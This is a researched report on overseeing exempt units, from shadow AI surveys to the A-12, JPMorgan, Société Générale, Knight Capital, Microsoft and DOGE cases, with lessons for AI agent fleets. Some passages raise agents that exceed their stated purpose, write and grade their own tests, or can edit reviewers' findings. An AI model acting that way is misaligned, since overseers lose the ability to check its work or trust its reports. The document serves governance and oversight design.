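Kopper and colleagues proposed the term business-managed IT for systems that a department runs openly, in agreement with the IT department. Suppose a sales team has built a tool for pricing quotes. The tool is shadow IT if the IT department has never heard of it. The same tool is business-managed IT if the two departments have agreed that sales will maintain the prices and IT will handle security checks and backups. Some cases fall in between, such as when managers have heard a rumour about the tool, or when everybody takes it for granted but it isn't in any official plan.

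The distinction matters because a company can do little about a system it doesn't know about, beyond setting general rules, training staff and searching for it. Klotz and colleagues explain that once the company has found the system, it can judge how critical the system is, decide whether to keep it, and divide the work of running it. Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017) describe companies that turned shadow IT into business-managed IT by splitting tasks between the department and IT.

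By this standard, a written exemption for an agent fleet is incomplete on its own, because it can list the rules a team may skip without specifying who checks the team's security, who keeps its backups and who takes over if the team leaves.

### How common is shadow AI?

The largest survey of workers is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The university's researchers led the design, data collection and analysis, though KPMG sells advice on managing AI.

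In the survey, 48% of employees who use AI said they had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool at least once. More than half (56%) had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and 63% had seen or heard of colleagues using them inappropriately. The answers were anonymous, but some people may still have been reluctant to admit to misuse. The figures include people who did these things only rarely, and 34% had put company information into a public tool at least "sometimes".

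A lack of approved tools probably explains some of this. Among employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it did.

More recent figures are higher, though less informative. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. The figures seem to come from Ricoh, which sells workplace technology, and PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, and both companies have an interest in customers worrying about unapproved tools.

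IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) draws on a yearly study of data breaches, which this time covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 43% of the organisations had incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches.

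The 43% is a share of organisations that had suffered a breach, so it doesn't show how many companies overall have had such an incident. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the sample isn't statistical, that the study draws different organisations each year, and that IBM sells the kinds of security products its findings favour. The rise from 20% to 43% is large enough to suggest a real increase, but its exact size is unreliable. The higher average cost doesn't show that shadow AI made those breaches more expensive, since companies that fail to notice unapproved tools may also be slow to notice intruders.

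IBM's definition covers any AI tool that staff run without approval, so it groups a clerk who pastes a letter into a chatbot with an engineer whose agents hold the company's cloud passwords. A separate count of unapproved agents would be far more useful for judging exempt units, but nobody seems to have published a reliable one. Many companies would struggle to count their own. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) notes that the accounts agents use can be hard to inventory, and that fewer than half of the organisations studied actively secure them.

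### Do bans drive use underground?

The usual lesson from shadow IT is that bans fail because staff carry on in secret. Haag and Eckhardt offered a possible explanation as a hypothesis for others to test. An employee starts using an unapproved tool because the official one is an obstacle. Blocking the unapproved tool would make the obstacle bigger, so the employee would look for another workaround and take more care to hide it.

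The Melbourne survey's report suggests that outright bans on generative AI may be ineffective. Among employees whose organisation had banned it, 67% reported using AI in ways that broke the rules or put sensitive material into public tools. The share was 56% where a policy guided the use of generative AI and 33% where there was no policy.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. An employee can't easily break a policy that doesn't exist, so some of the difference comes from how the question was asked. A company that has caught staff leaking customer data also has more reason to impose a ban, in which case the misuse caused the ban. Only 6% of employees reported a ban.

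The survey's misuse rates also cover only people who use AI, and a ban should reduce the number of users. For example, if a company with no policy has 600 AI users and 33% of them misuse it, 198 people are misusing AI. If a ban cuts the number of users to 200 and 67% of them misuse it, the total falls to 134, about a third fewer, even though the rate has doubled. On the survey's figures, any ban that more than halved the number of users would have reduced the number of people misusing AI.

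Many people ignore bans, but nobody has shown that bans increase hidden use. Klotz and colleagues doubt that a complete ban on shadow IT is reasonable, mainly because the company would lose the benefits. They make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, where strict prohibition may make more sense. An agent that can issue refunds or delete servers would often fall under that exception.

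A ban can still do harm by discouraging people from reporting accidents. If an unapproved agent emails the wrong customers, an employee who expects to be fired for using it may spend the first hour hiding the evidence instead of calling the security team. A company could keep the ban and promise leniency to anyone who reports such an accident quickly.

### Does a register do better?

The alternative is to keep a register of the tools that departments run themselves and give each tool's owner a few light duties. The owner might have to name a deputy, state what data the tool uses and explain how to switch it off. This would address the "Hit by a Bus" scenario and let the IT department concentrate on the tools that could do serious damage.

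The evidence for registers comes mostly from case studies like those of Zimmermann and colleagues. No study in this literature seems to have compared similar companies, some with a ban and some with a register, and counted the hidden tools afterwards. The main argument for a register is that a company can't assign duties for a system it doesn't know about. That is a good argument, but a company can't use it to predict how many people will sign up.

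Webfuse suggests one reason teams might not register their tools. Its team was open about its work and ended up inside a division with other priorities. If the first teams to register their tools lose control of them, other teams will notice. Registration also has to be quick, because nobody will fill in a form 50 times a day for the single-task agents that Oswal and Cadeddu warn about. A register of teams and their purposes would be easier to keep up to date, with software recording the individual agents.

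A company also needs to know how much its register is missing. ComplexDiscovery recommends checking network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Only 29% of the organisations in IBM's study regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34% the year before.

A company can compare two lists of projects to estimate roughly how many are on neither. Suppose the register lists 40 agent projects, a network search finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The search found half of the registered projects. If it also found half of the unregistered ones, there are about 100 projects in total, and 30 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because people who avoid the register are likely to avoid the search too.

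### An unapproved spreadsheet does not act by itself

Much of the tolerance that researchers recommend for shadow IT depends on a person having to act before a tool's mistake does any damage. If a spreadsheet lists the wrong refunds, no money is lost until somebody pays them, and that person may notice the mistake. An agent with access to the payment system can draw up the list and send the money itself.

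Office robots are a closer comparison, since they also act without anyone at the keyboard. But a company that finds a robot can read and test its recorded steps, while an agent has no fixed steps. A register entry such as "answers supplier emails" describes what the owner wants the agent to do, but the agent may be able to do much more with the same login.

Agent fleets can also grow faster than a department's spreadsheets did. Staff had to build each spreadsheet, but agents that can start other agents can multiply overnight. A yearly inventory, which was often good enough for spreadsheets, would miss most of an agent fleet.

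Companies could often discover shadow IT late without much harm. When a university discovered a department's second set of books, it could compare them with the official ones and correct the differences. But a company that discovers an unapproved agent after three months may find that it has been making payments all that time. The company can reasonably let staff register an agent that summarises meetings after they start using it, but an agent that can move money or change live systems needs a named owner, and someone able to stop it, before its first run.

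## How have skunkworks and other exempt units been overseen?

Naming an owner for an exempt unit helps little if the owner hears about trouble late or keeps quiet about it. Governments and companies learned this from units they set apart long before AI agents existed. Lockheed, the US Navy and JPMorgan each gave a small group unusual freedom, and their experiences show that an exempt unit can have excellent records and hundreds of alarms and still surprise its sponsors.

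### Lockheed's Skunk Works

In June 1943 the US Army's air force wanted a jet fighter quickly, and the Lockheed engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson started work on a handshake. The formal contract arrived four months later, on October 16, according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*. By then Johnson's team was most of the way through the 143 days it took to design and build the plane, a week less than the customer had allowed. The team became known as the Skunk Works, and a skunkworks now means any small, officially approved team that works outside normal company procedures so that it can move fast.

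By the early 1950s Johnson had turned these habits into 14 rules, several of which remove controls. According to Libarynth's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works*, which copies Lockheed's version, the manager has practically complete control of the program and reports to a division president or higher. The rules restrict the number of people with any connection to the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10% and 25% of the usual number. The unit also does its own inspections, which the customer does not repeat, and flight-tests its own aircraft.

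In return, Johnson accepted a few strict duties. The unit had to write as few reports as possible but record important work thoroughly. Every month it had to review its costs with the customer, including the projected cost of finishing. Without that projection, a team that had spent $40 million of a $100 million budget could appear to be on track even if the remaining work would cost $90 million, putting it $30 million over budget. Johnson's rule also warned against surprising the customer with overruns.

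Under another rule, the specification should be agreed well before the contract and should list the important military requirements that the unit does not intend to meet, with the reasons. This written exemption is fairly demanding because the customer can object to each item before paying anything. StrongDM's charter, by comparison, doesn't leave the decision to a customer.

Very few outsiders could see into the Skunk Works. The rules given in *Skunk Works* (Rich and Janos, 1994) strictly controlled outsiders' access, but they also required absolute trust and daily contact between the unit and the military project office. Johnson wanted that office to be small and strong. A few people on the customer's side therefore saw nearly everything and had the authority to act on it.

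The arrangement didn't prevent overruns. In 1960 the CIA ordered 12 Oxcart spy planes, forerunners of the SR-71 Blackbird, for about $97 million. Titanium proved very hard to work with, and the CIA cut its order to ten planes for about $161 million, roughly doubling the price of each. But the agency learned of the problem while it could still change the order, and it sent an engineer to Lockheed to monitor the work and report back.

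In the late 1950s the Air Force was paying the Skunk Works to design Suntan, a spy plane fuelled by liquid hydrogen. Johnson concluded that the plane could not fly far enough to be worth building and told the Air Force, which cancelled it. Lockheed Martin still runs the Skunk Works.

The monthly cost review was the weak point because it relied on the unit's own figures. A manager with practically complete control of a program also controls most of what the customer hears about it. Johnson seems to have been candid, but nothing in the 14 rules would have exposed a successor who wasn't.

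### Special access programs and the A-12

The US Defense Department formally classes its most secret projects as special access programs. Staff need individual permission to learn about one, even if they already hold a high security clearance. Since December 1987, section 119 of Title 10 has given these programs their own reporting line to Congress. The official text on govinfo requires the Secretary of Defense to report on them to the defence committees by March 1 each year. According to PolicyRisk's *§119 Special Access Programs*, the report gives each program's short description, main milestones, actual cost for every past year and estimated total cost. The secretary must notify the committees 30 days before starting a new program, and may restrict the most sensitive details to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

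Congress therefore sees roughly what the secretary sees. This did not help Congress oversee the A-12, a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers, because the secretary had been misled too.

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the contract to develop the A-12 aircraft in January 1988. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives the ceiling price as $4.777 billion, and the companies were to pay any costs above it. A Pentagon office of cost analysts routinely checked contractors' figures on most large defence contracts, and often spotted overruns before the armed services admitted to them. Abba (2026), who was the office's senior analyst, describes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* how the program's classification kept the office out. Officials on the program also dropped standard reporting procedures and passed on information by word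 of mouth, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

The companies still sent good monthly cost reports to the Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld. Analysts can use such reports to forecast a program's final cost by dividing the budgeted cost of the work done so far by its actual cost. If work budgeted at $100 million has cost $125 million, the result is 0.8, and a $1 billion program that continues in the same way will cost $1 billion ÷ 0.8, or $1.25 billion. Christensen, who has studied overruns on many defence contracts, notes that this forecast was a reasonable lower bound on the final cost of hundreds of finished programs. In April 1990, with the A-12 37% complete, the companies had overspent by $459 million, yet they predicted a final overrun of only $354 million, which meant they expected to recover $105 million on the remaining,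 harder work.

People inside the government had seen signs of an overrun much earlier. In March and July 1989, a Navy cost analyst told Elberfeld that the contract might exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million, but Elberfeld gave superiors a lower figure. That October, the Pentagon comptroller's staff wrote a paper projecting an overrun of $500 million above the ceiling. They withdrew it after the Navy Secretary and John Betti, the under secretary in charge of weapons buying, disagreed with it.

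On March 26, 1990, during a wider review of aircraft programs, the Pentagon let Abba's office see the A-12's cost reports. Gary Christle, who headed the office, concluded within about a day that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. Staff mentioned the estimate in briefings to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney but gave it little emphasis. Betti later told the Inspector General that Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the program because its secrecy rules had excluded his office for two years. The exclusion therefore delayed the warning and gave Betti a reason to discount it.

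Betti asked the two companies instead. General Dynamics acknowledged an overrun of $100 million to $300 million but said the companies could absorb it. McDonnell Douglas acknowledged no overrun. On April 17 Betti passed the companies' views to Cheney but left out the Pentagon staff's own estimate. Nine days later Cheney told Congress that the program was on course.

On May 4 the companies admitted to Elberfeld that they would very probably break the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of acquisition, but Elberfeld's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution, because Cann "may give me a solution I may not like". Calvert had Elberfeld reduce the briefing to a two-page paper, which was then cut to one page. Finally, Calvert told Elberfeld not to bring it to a meeting with Cann about ordering the first six production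 aircraft. Elberfeld attended and said nothing. On May 31 the Navy ordered the six aircraft for $1.198 billion, and the next day the companies formally reported the overrun.

Cheney refused to bail out the companies, and the Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991. The plane had never flown. The Pentagon had spent about $3 billion by then, according to *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office. The Navy censured and reassigned two officers and asked another to retire early, and Betti resigned. The companies sued, and the case lasted until 2014.

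### Was secrecy to blame?

Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had operated them properly. He also suspected that other defence programs had similar trouble, because of what he called an "abiding cultural problem" that suppressed realistic estimates. If Beach was right, secrecy worsened the problem but was not its root cause. The comptroller's staff had enough access to foresee the overrun, but this did not change the outcome.

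Most of the people who handled the bad news stood to lose by passing it on. The government would have reduced its regular payments to the companies if they had forecast an overrun, and Calvert risked losing control of the decision. Beach's team found Betti's conduct appropriate, but the Inspector General thought Betti was wrong to accept general assurances without making the Navy or the companies show an error in Christle's analysis. The Inspector General's view seems fairer, because Betti could have insisted that somebody check the analysis without knowing whether it was right.

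The inquiry recommended that program managers rank their five biggest challenges and give a best case, a worst case and a best estimate for each. This makes it harder to present only the good news, though a manager can still understate the worst case. In a later report on the culture of weapons buying, GAO argued that the government must reward candour and penalize undue optimism if it wants program sponsors to be forthright. The Navy set a mixed example, since Abba reports that Elberfeld stayed on the promotion list for admiral.

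In January 1990, government cost analysts visited General Dynamics, where security rules required them to leave their notes with the company. The company then lost a set. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gives a contractor control over its overseers' work. A company could easily repeat this mistake by storing a reviewer's findings about an agent team on systems that the team's agents can edit.

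### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion in 2012. No charter exempted the office from the bank's rules, but an internal task force later acknowledged that risk managers had watched it less closely than businesses with outside clients because it had none. The office's risk committee rarely met, and most of the people who attended worked for the office.

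The office's London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge against losses elsewhere. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. One trader's positions became so large that rivals nicknamed him the London Whale.

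The office had risk limits and warning levels, but it breached them more than 330 times between January 1 and April 30, 2012. Traders, managers and risk staff received notices of the breaches but mostly ignored them or ended the breach by raising the limit. A unit that can breach a limit without consequence is exempt from it in practice, and this exemption is particularly misleading because anyone reading the rulebook will think the limit applies.

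In January the office's trades pushed the entire bank over its limit for value-at-risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in a day under fairly normal conditions. Senior executives approved a temporary increase. Then the bank adopted a new model, which the office itself had developed. The office's value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. The change ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk.

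The new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 90 to 110, the correct answer is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, but the spreadsheet gave 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. An independent reviewer could have found it with a calculator, but the bank's model reviewers had approved the model without making sure the office fixed its known weaknesses. The bank withdrew the model in May.

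A different measure did give a useful warning in late February, when it showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's senior risk officer dismissed the result as garbage. The eventual loss was about $6.2 billion. The two figures are so close partly by luck, but the risk officer had no good reason to reject the result without investigating it.

The traders also began to choose prices that made their positions look better. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same derivatives and valued them less favorably, and trading partners were disputing the London office's prices, so anyone who compared the prices could have seen the discrepancy. JPMorgan later lowered its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

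### What JPMorgan told its supervisors

The bank's main supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency with examiners stationed at JPMorgan. In 2010 the examiners criticised the investment office for documenting its decisions poorly. Ina Drew, who ran it, objected that senior management already knew what was going on and that there was little need for more controls or reports.

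In January 2012 Drew's office told the OCC that it planned to shrink the derivatives portfolio, but the portfolio tripled. The bank left the portfolio's results out of its routine reports, and when examiners asked questions, it answered with general assurances and aggregate figures that hid the losses. But the OCC had received notices of some breaches and of the new model, and didn't follow them up. It also didn't promptly notice when some regular reports failed to arrive.

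Drew ordered the traders to stop in late March. Newspapers reported on the Whale's positions in early April, and on April 13 the bank's finance chief assured investors that regulators were fully informed about them, which the subcommittee found was untrue. The OCC learned the scale of the losses in early May, only days before the public did. Drew left the bank that month, and in 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million in penalties to four regulators.

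Several layers of management at JPMorgan had most of the numbers relevant to its losses, unlike in some other banking scandals, where one rogue trader worked in secret.

### Who heard the bad news in time

The number of controls does not explain the difference between these units. The Skunk Works had the fewest, while investigators praised the A-12 program's cost systems and JPMorgan's office set off an alarm almost three times a day.

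A better explanation is the distance between the people who knew the numbers and someone who could act on them. Johnson dealt every day with a small customer office that could cut an order. On the A-12, a warning from Elberfeld had to go through Calvert, Cann and Betti before it reached Cheney, and each could soften it or hold it back. At JPMorgan, the traders, the people who set the prices and those who built the risk model all worked for Drew.

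A small customer office does not guarantee good oversight, though. Elberfeld's program office was small, had daily contact with the contractors and held full authority over the program on paper, much as Johnson's rules prescribe, but its staff came to see their job as protecting the A-12. A company that assigns an executive sponsor to an agent team should expect the sponsor to become somewhat protective of it too, especially if the sponsor has told the board how much money the team will save. Christle's office was useful because nobody in it needed the A-12 to succeed. A similar reviewer for an agent team would need access from the first day, so that no one could later dismiss the reviewer as a newcomer.

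Oversight also depends on how easily outsiders can check the work. Johnson's customers could see within months whether a plane flew. The London office's derivatives portfolio had no such test, and its reported value depended on prices that the traders chose. Agent fleets fall somewhere in between. The Bun rewrite was about as easy to check as an aircraft, but a unit that writes its own tests and grades its own results is closer to the London office.

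Famous successes are also a selected sample. Nobody has a list of all the skunkworks that companies have set up, including those that closed without producing anything. People still study the Skunk Works because it built the U-2 and the SR-71, and most accounts of its methods come from Lockheed or from people who worked there. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* observes that competitors found the methods hard to replicate, and quotes Johnson's complaint that others had very seldom followed the formula. They may have copied the freedom but left out the monthly cost review, or the formula may have needed Johnson, generous Cold War budgets and a customer who understood aircraft.

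The A-12 and London office cases are also a skewed sample, but toward failure, because investigators rarely spend months reconstructing who knew what unless someone has lost billions. Plenty of other units may have ignored their limits and been lucky. These histories can show where bad news stops being passed on, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely its own exempt team is to fail.

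## How have access controls and audits failed before?

JPMorgan's managers knew that their London office was breaching its risk limits, and they raised the limits. Many access failures happen because a warning goes to people who aren't responsible for reading it, or because an old account keeps permissions that nobody remembers granting. Société Générale, the broker Knight Capital, Microsoft and several US federal agencies all had rules that should have prevented their failures. Official reports, company accounts and court filings show where those rules failed.

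### Société Générale, 2008

The French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on the trades of one employee, Jérôme Kerviel. His desk was supposed to take very little risk. It bought one set of investments, sold another that was nearly identical, and earned the small difference in price. According to Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), Kerviel had previously spent five years in the middle offices, which check traders' work, and knew the bank's procedures very well.

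Kerviel made huge one-way bets on share indices and hid them behind fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. The desk's net position had to stay within €125 million. If the books showed a real purchase of €30 billion and a fictitious sale of €30 billion, the net position was zero, so the desk appeared to be within its limit. The gross position, which adds the two trades together, would have been €60 billion. The French banking regulator's decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), criticised the bank for setting no limit on gross positions.

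French rules also required strict independence between the staff who made trades and the staff who validated them. The bank had separate departments for these jobs, but traders on Kerviel's desk could create, change and delete trades in the computer system. A project to remove this ability was not due to reach the desk until 2008. Kerviel's assistant, who reported to the operations division, was meant to provide the first check on him but entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The bank's inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and they left the question of collusion to the courts.

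Société Générale said at first that Kerviel had misused colleagues' access codes. Its *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) withdrew seven suspected incidents as unproven, and the inspectors' final report found no case of him using a colleague's login without that person's knowledge. Stronger passwords would therefore have made little difference, because his own permissions were enough for what he did.

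### Seventy-four alerts

Société Générale's final *Mission Green* report (2008) lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. In May 2007 staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June the accounts department found two discrepancies, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion, between Kerviel's trades and a subsidiary's records. It asked the operations division for an explanation, was told that someone had entered the wrong trading partner, and did not tell senior managers.

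In nearly every case, staff followed the procedure, which required them to clear up discrepancies but not to test the explanation or report large amounts to their superiors. Kerviel helped them clear up discrepancies by cancelling or changing the trade in question. PwC (2008), which reviewed the bank's controls for its board, concluded that the bank had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation was true.

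Different people also handled different alerts, because the control teams were organised by product and Kerviel varied the type of fictitious trade. The Commission bancaire found that the bank had no system for detecting when one trader was causing an unusual number of alerts.

Kerviel's managers were in the best position to act. The desk had no direct manager from January 12 to April 1, 2007. During that time the hidden position grew to about €5.5 billion, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main portfolio. The new manager had no trading background and did not read the database of daily trades, which the inspectors believe would have exposed the fraud. Kerviel reported €25 million in 2007 from trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors calculated that the strategy he was using could explain only about €3 million. A more senior manager formally raised, four times,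 Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays and accepted the explanation each time.

The bank also received warnings from outside. In November 2007 the exchange Eurex sent it two letters about Kerviel's trading. One mentioned that he had bought 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. Compliance staff collected Kerviel's answers and passed them to his manager, who did not react. According to the French Ministry of the Economy's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), the bank's supervisors inspected it 17 times in 2006 and 2007, and wrote to its chief executive in March 2007 to call for stronger control teams.

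The fraud came to light partly because Kerviel could not delete every copy of the records. On January 8, 2008, a risk team asked about eight enormous trades. The employee who received Kerviel's answer later admitted not understanding it. Kerviel cancelled the trades the next day, and the alert disappeared. But the accounts department had already received its own copy of the data to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and on January 15 the result was far too high. Staff investigated, and on January 19 the large bank that Kerviel had named as the other party said it did not recognise the trades.

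By then Kerviel had a real position of €49 billion, about 390 times the desk's limit. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing it, and Kerviel's hidden 2007 profit of €1.5 billion reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion.

The bank's inspectors blamed weak supervision and missing controls, but they were investigating their own employer, and PwC did not formally review their work. The regulator was harsher, fining the bank €4 million for serious deficiencies and rejecting the defence that top management had not known about them. Kerviel claimed that the bank knew about the bets, while the inspectors found that neither managers nor colleagues knew how large they were or how he hid them. The criminal courts convicted Kerviel, but in 2016 an appeals court cut the damages he owed from the full €4.9 billion to €1 million because it found deficiencies in the bank's oversight too (Euronews, *French court cuts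 damages owed by rogue trader Jerome Kerviel*, 2016). In *Kerviel case* (2016), Société Générale accepts that its controls had weaknesses but says they failed because of deliberate fraud.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent out millions of orders that no customer had placed. Nobody at the firm was trying to deceive anyone. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the incident in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

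Knight's order router split each customer order, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders to send to exchanges. Until 2003 the router used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything started it.

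In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and on the eighth server that switch still started the old function. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, but the router's team had none, and no second technician checked the work.

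At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff could have used that hour and a half to find the fault before the firm lost any money.

After the market opened, the faulty server received 212 customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million closing these positions.

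Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building when the market opened, in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and could not stop the orders. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and these began sending unwanted orders too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

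The SEC concluded that a simple second check of Knight's installation could have prevented the disaster. That is probably right, though a second technician can also miss a server. A better safeguard would have been a program that compared the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered and stopped the router when the numbers diverged. If the program had taken a minute to act, Knight might have lost around $10 million.

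### What Knight's reviewers checked

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011, before a new rule on automated trading took effect. The compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some written review procedures required them to evaluate a control or just record that it existed.

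The list left out one of Knight's trading desks until July 2012, even though that desk had recently made several erroneous trades. In March 2012 the chief executive signed an annual certificate that was supposed to confirm that the controls complied with the rule. Because of a drafting mistake, it said only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and the chief executive did not notice.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery and the same desk kept quoting prices based on the test data on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system further and added an item to a checklist, but did not look for other systems that could send out bad orders.

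According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the agency's first case under the market access rule. The firm's trading loss from the failure was almost 40 times the penalty.

### Microsoft, 2023–24

Test systems caused more serious trouble at Microsoft. On January 19, 2024, the company disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, had read some of its corporate email. The victims included senior leaders and cybersecurity staff, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024).

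The attackers first got into an account in an old test environment. Companies keep test environments separate from live ones so that a mistake or intruder in one can't affect the other, and they often protect the test environments less carefully. This account required only a password, with no second proof of identity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise*.

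But the test and corporate environments were not really separate. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) explains that the attackers found an old test application that still had elevated access to the corporate environment. Such an application has its own permissions and can use them without a person logging in, so it can keep working after a company closes an employee's account. Microsoft also warns that intruders can use these applications to keep their access after losing the account they first used to get in.

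The application's permission was a clear example of standing access. Presumably someone had needed the permission for a test. The application's owner could have deleted it when the test ended, and the administrators of the corporate environment could have withdrawn its permission at any time. Neither would have had an obvious reason to check, because an unused application causes no trouble.

Intruders targeted Microsoft's corporate email accounts from November 2023 to January 2024, according to Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12 and responded immediately. Its investigators were able to trace the intruders' activity in its logs, according to the trade publication SC Media, but the intruders had been reading email for weeks before anyone stopped them.

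Most of the public detail comes from Microsoft itself, which had good reason to publish advice quickly but less reason to explain who had left the permission in place.

### DOGE teams at federal agencies, 2025

Access at all three companies was wider than managers realised, but at US federal agencies in 2025, wide access was the policy. On January 20, President Trump turned an existing White House technology office into the US DOGE Service, which was to modernise government software and cut waste. In his executive order, he told agency heads to give it full and prompt access to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The order also required strict data protection, and the Privacy Act of 1974 generally limits access to personal records to agency staff who need them for their duties. The order did not specify which of an agency's ordinary controls a DOGE team could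 skip.

The disputed access at the Treasury was to the systems of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments. The Treasury told Congress on February 4 that the access would be read-only. A week later Joseph Gioeli, a deputy commissioner at the bureau, admitted in a sworn declaration in *New York v. Trump* that on February 5 the bureau had mistakenly given one engineer permission to change a payment database as well as read it.

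Staff noticed the error the next morning and corrected it. Gioeli said the bureau's initial review of its logs indicated that the engineer had used the database only in a supervised session. To the bureau's knowledge, the engineer had changed nothing and had not known that changes were possible. In March, another Treasury filing disclosed that the same engineer had emailed a spreadsheet of personal information to two officials at another agency without the encryption or approval that Treasury policy required. Treasury considered the risk low because the spreadsheet contained names but no Social Security numbers.

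On February 21, Judge Jeannette Vargas blocked the team's access. She made a preliminary finding that the states suing the Treasury would probably show that it had granted the access too hastily, with too little attention to the risks. She later relaxed the order as the Treasury documented the team's training and vetting.

In April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander restricted the DOGE team's access to personal records at the Social Security Administration because the agency had not shown why the team needed so many of them. The Supreme Court suspended her order in June while the case continued. In August the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud environment without independent security oversight. According to the complaint, security staff had warned of the risk, and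 the agency's chief information officer accepted it in writing, judging that the business need outweighed it. The agency denied that the data was exposed. It said the environment was long established and cut off from the internet, and that it knew of no compromise.

In January 2026 the government corrected its earlier statements to the court in that lawsuit. It acknowledged that DOGE team members had shared data in March 2025 through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved for this purpose. At that point, the agency still could not determine exactly what they had shared.

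Daniel Berulis worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025, he alleged that DOGE staff had received extremely powerful accounts whose activity was not to be logged, and that a large amount of data had then left the agency. The board denied giving DOGE access to its systems and said its own investigation had found no breach.

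The Treasury's mistake is the best documented of these cases and the least harmful. The bureau kept logs, and its staff found the wrong permission within a day. If Berulis is right that the labour board's logs are missing, the board may never be able to prove what happened, even if nobody did anything wrong.

### The causes compared

| Cause | Where it occurred | Effect of fast software |
|---|---|---|
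| Standing access left behind | Microsoft's old test application | Worse, because software can find and use a forgotten permission sooner |
| Duties not separated | Kerviel could enter and delete trades; one Knight technician installed code unchecked; at Social Security, officials allegedly overrode security staff | Much worse, because one unchecked actor can do far more |
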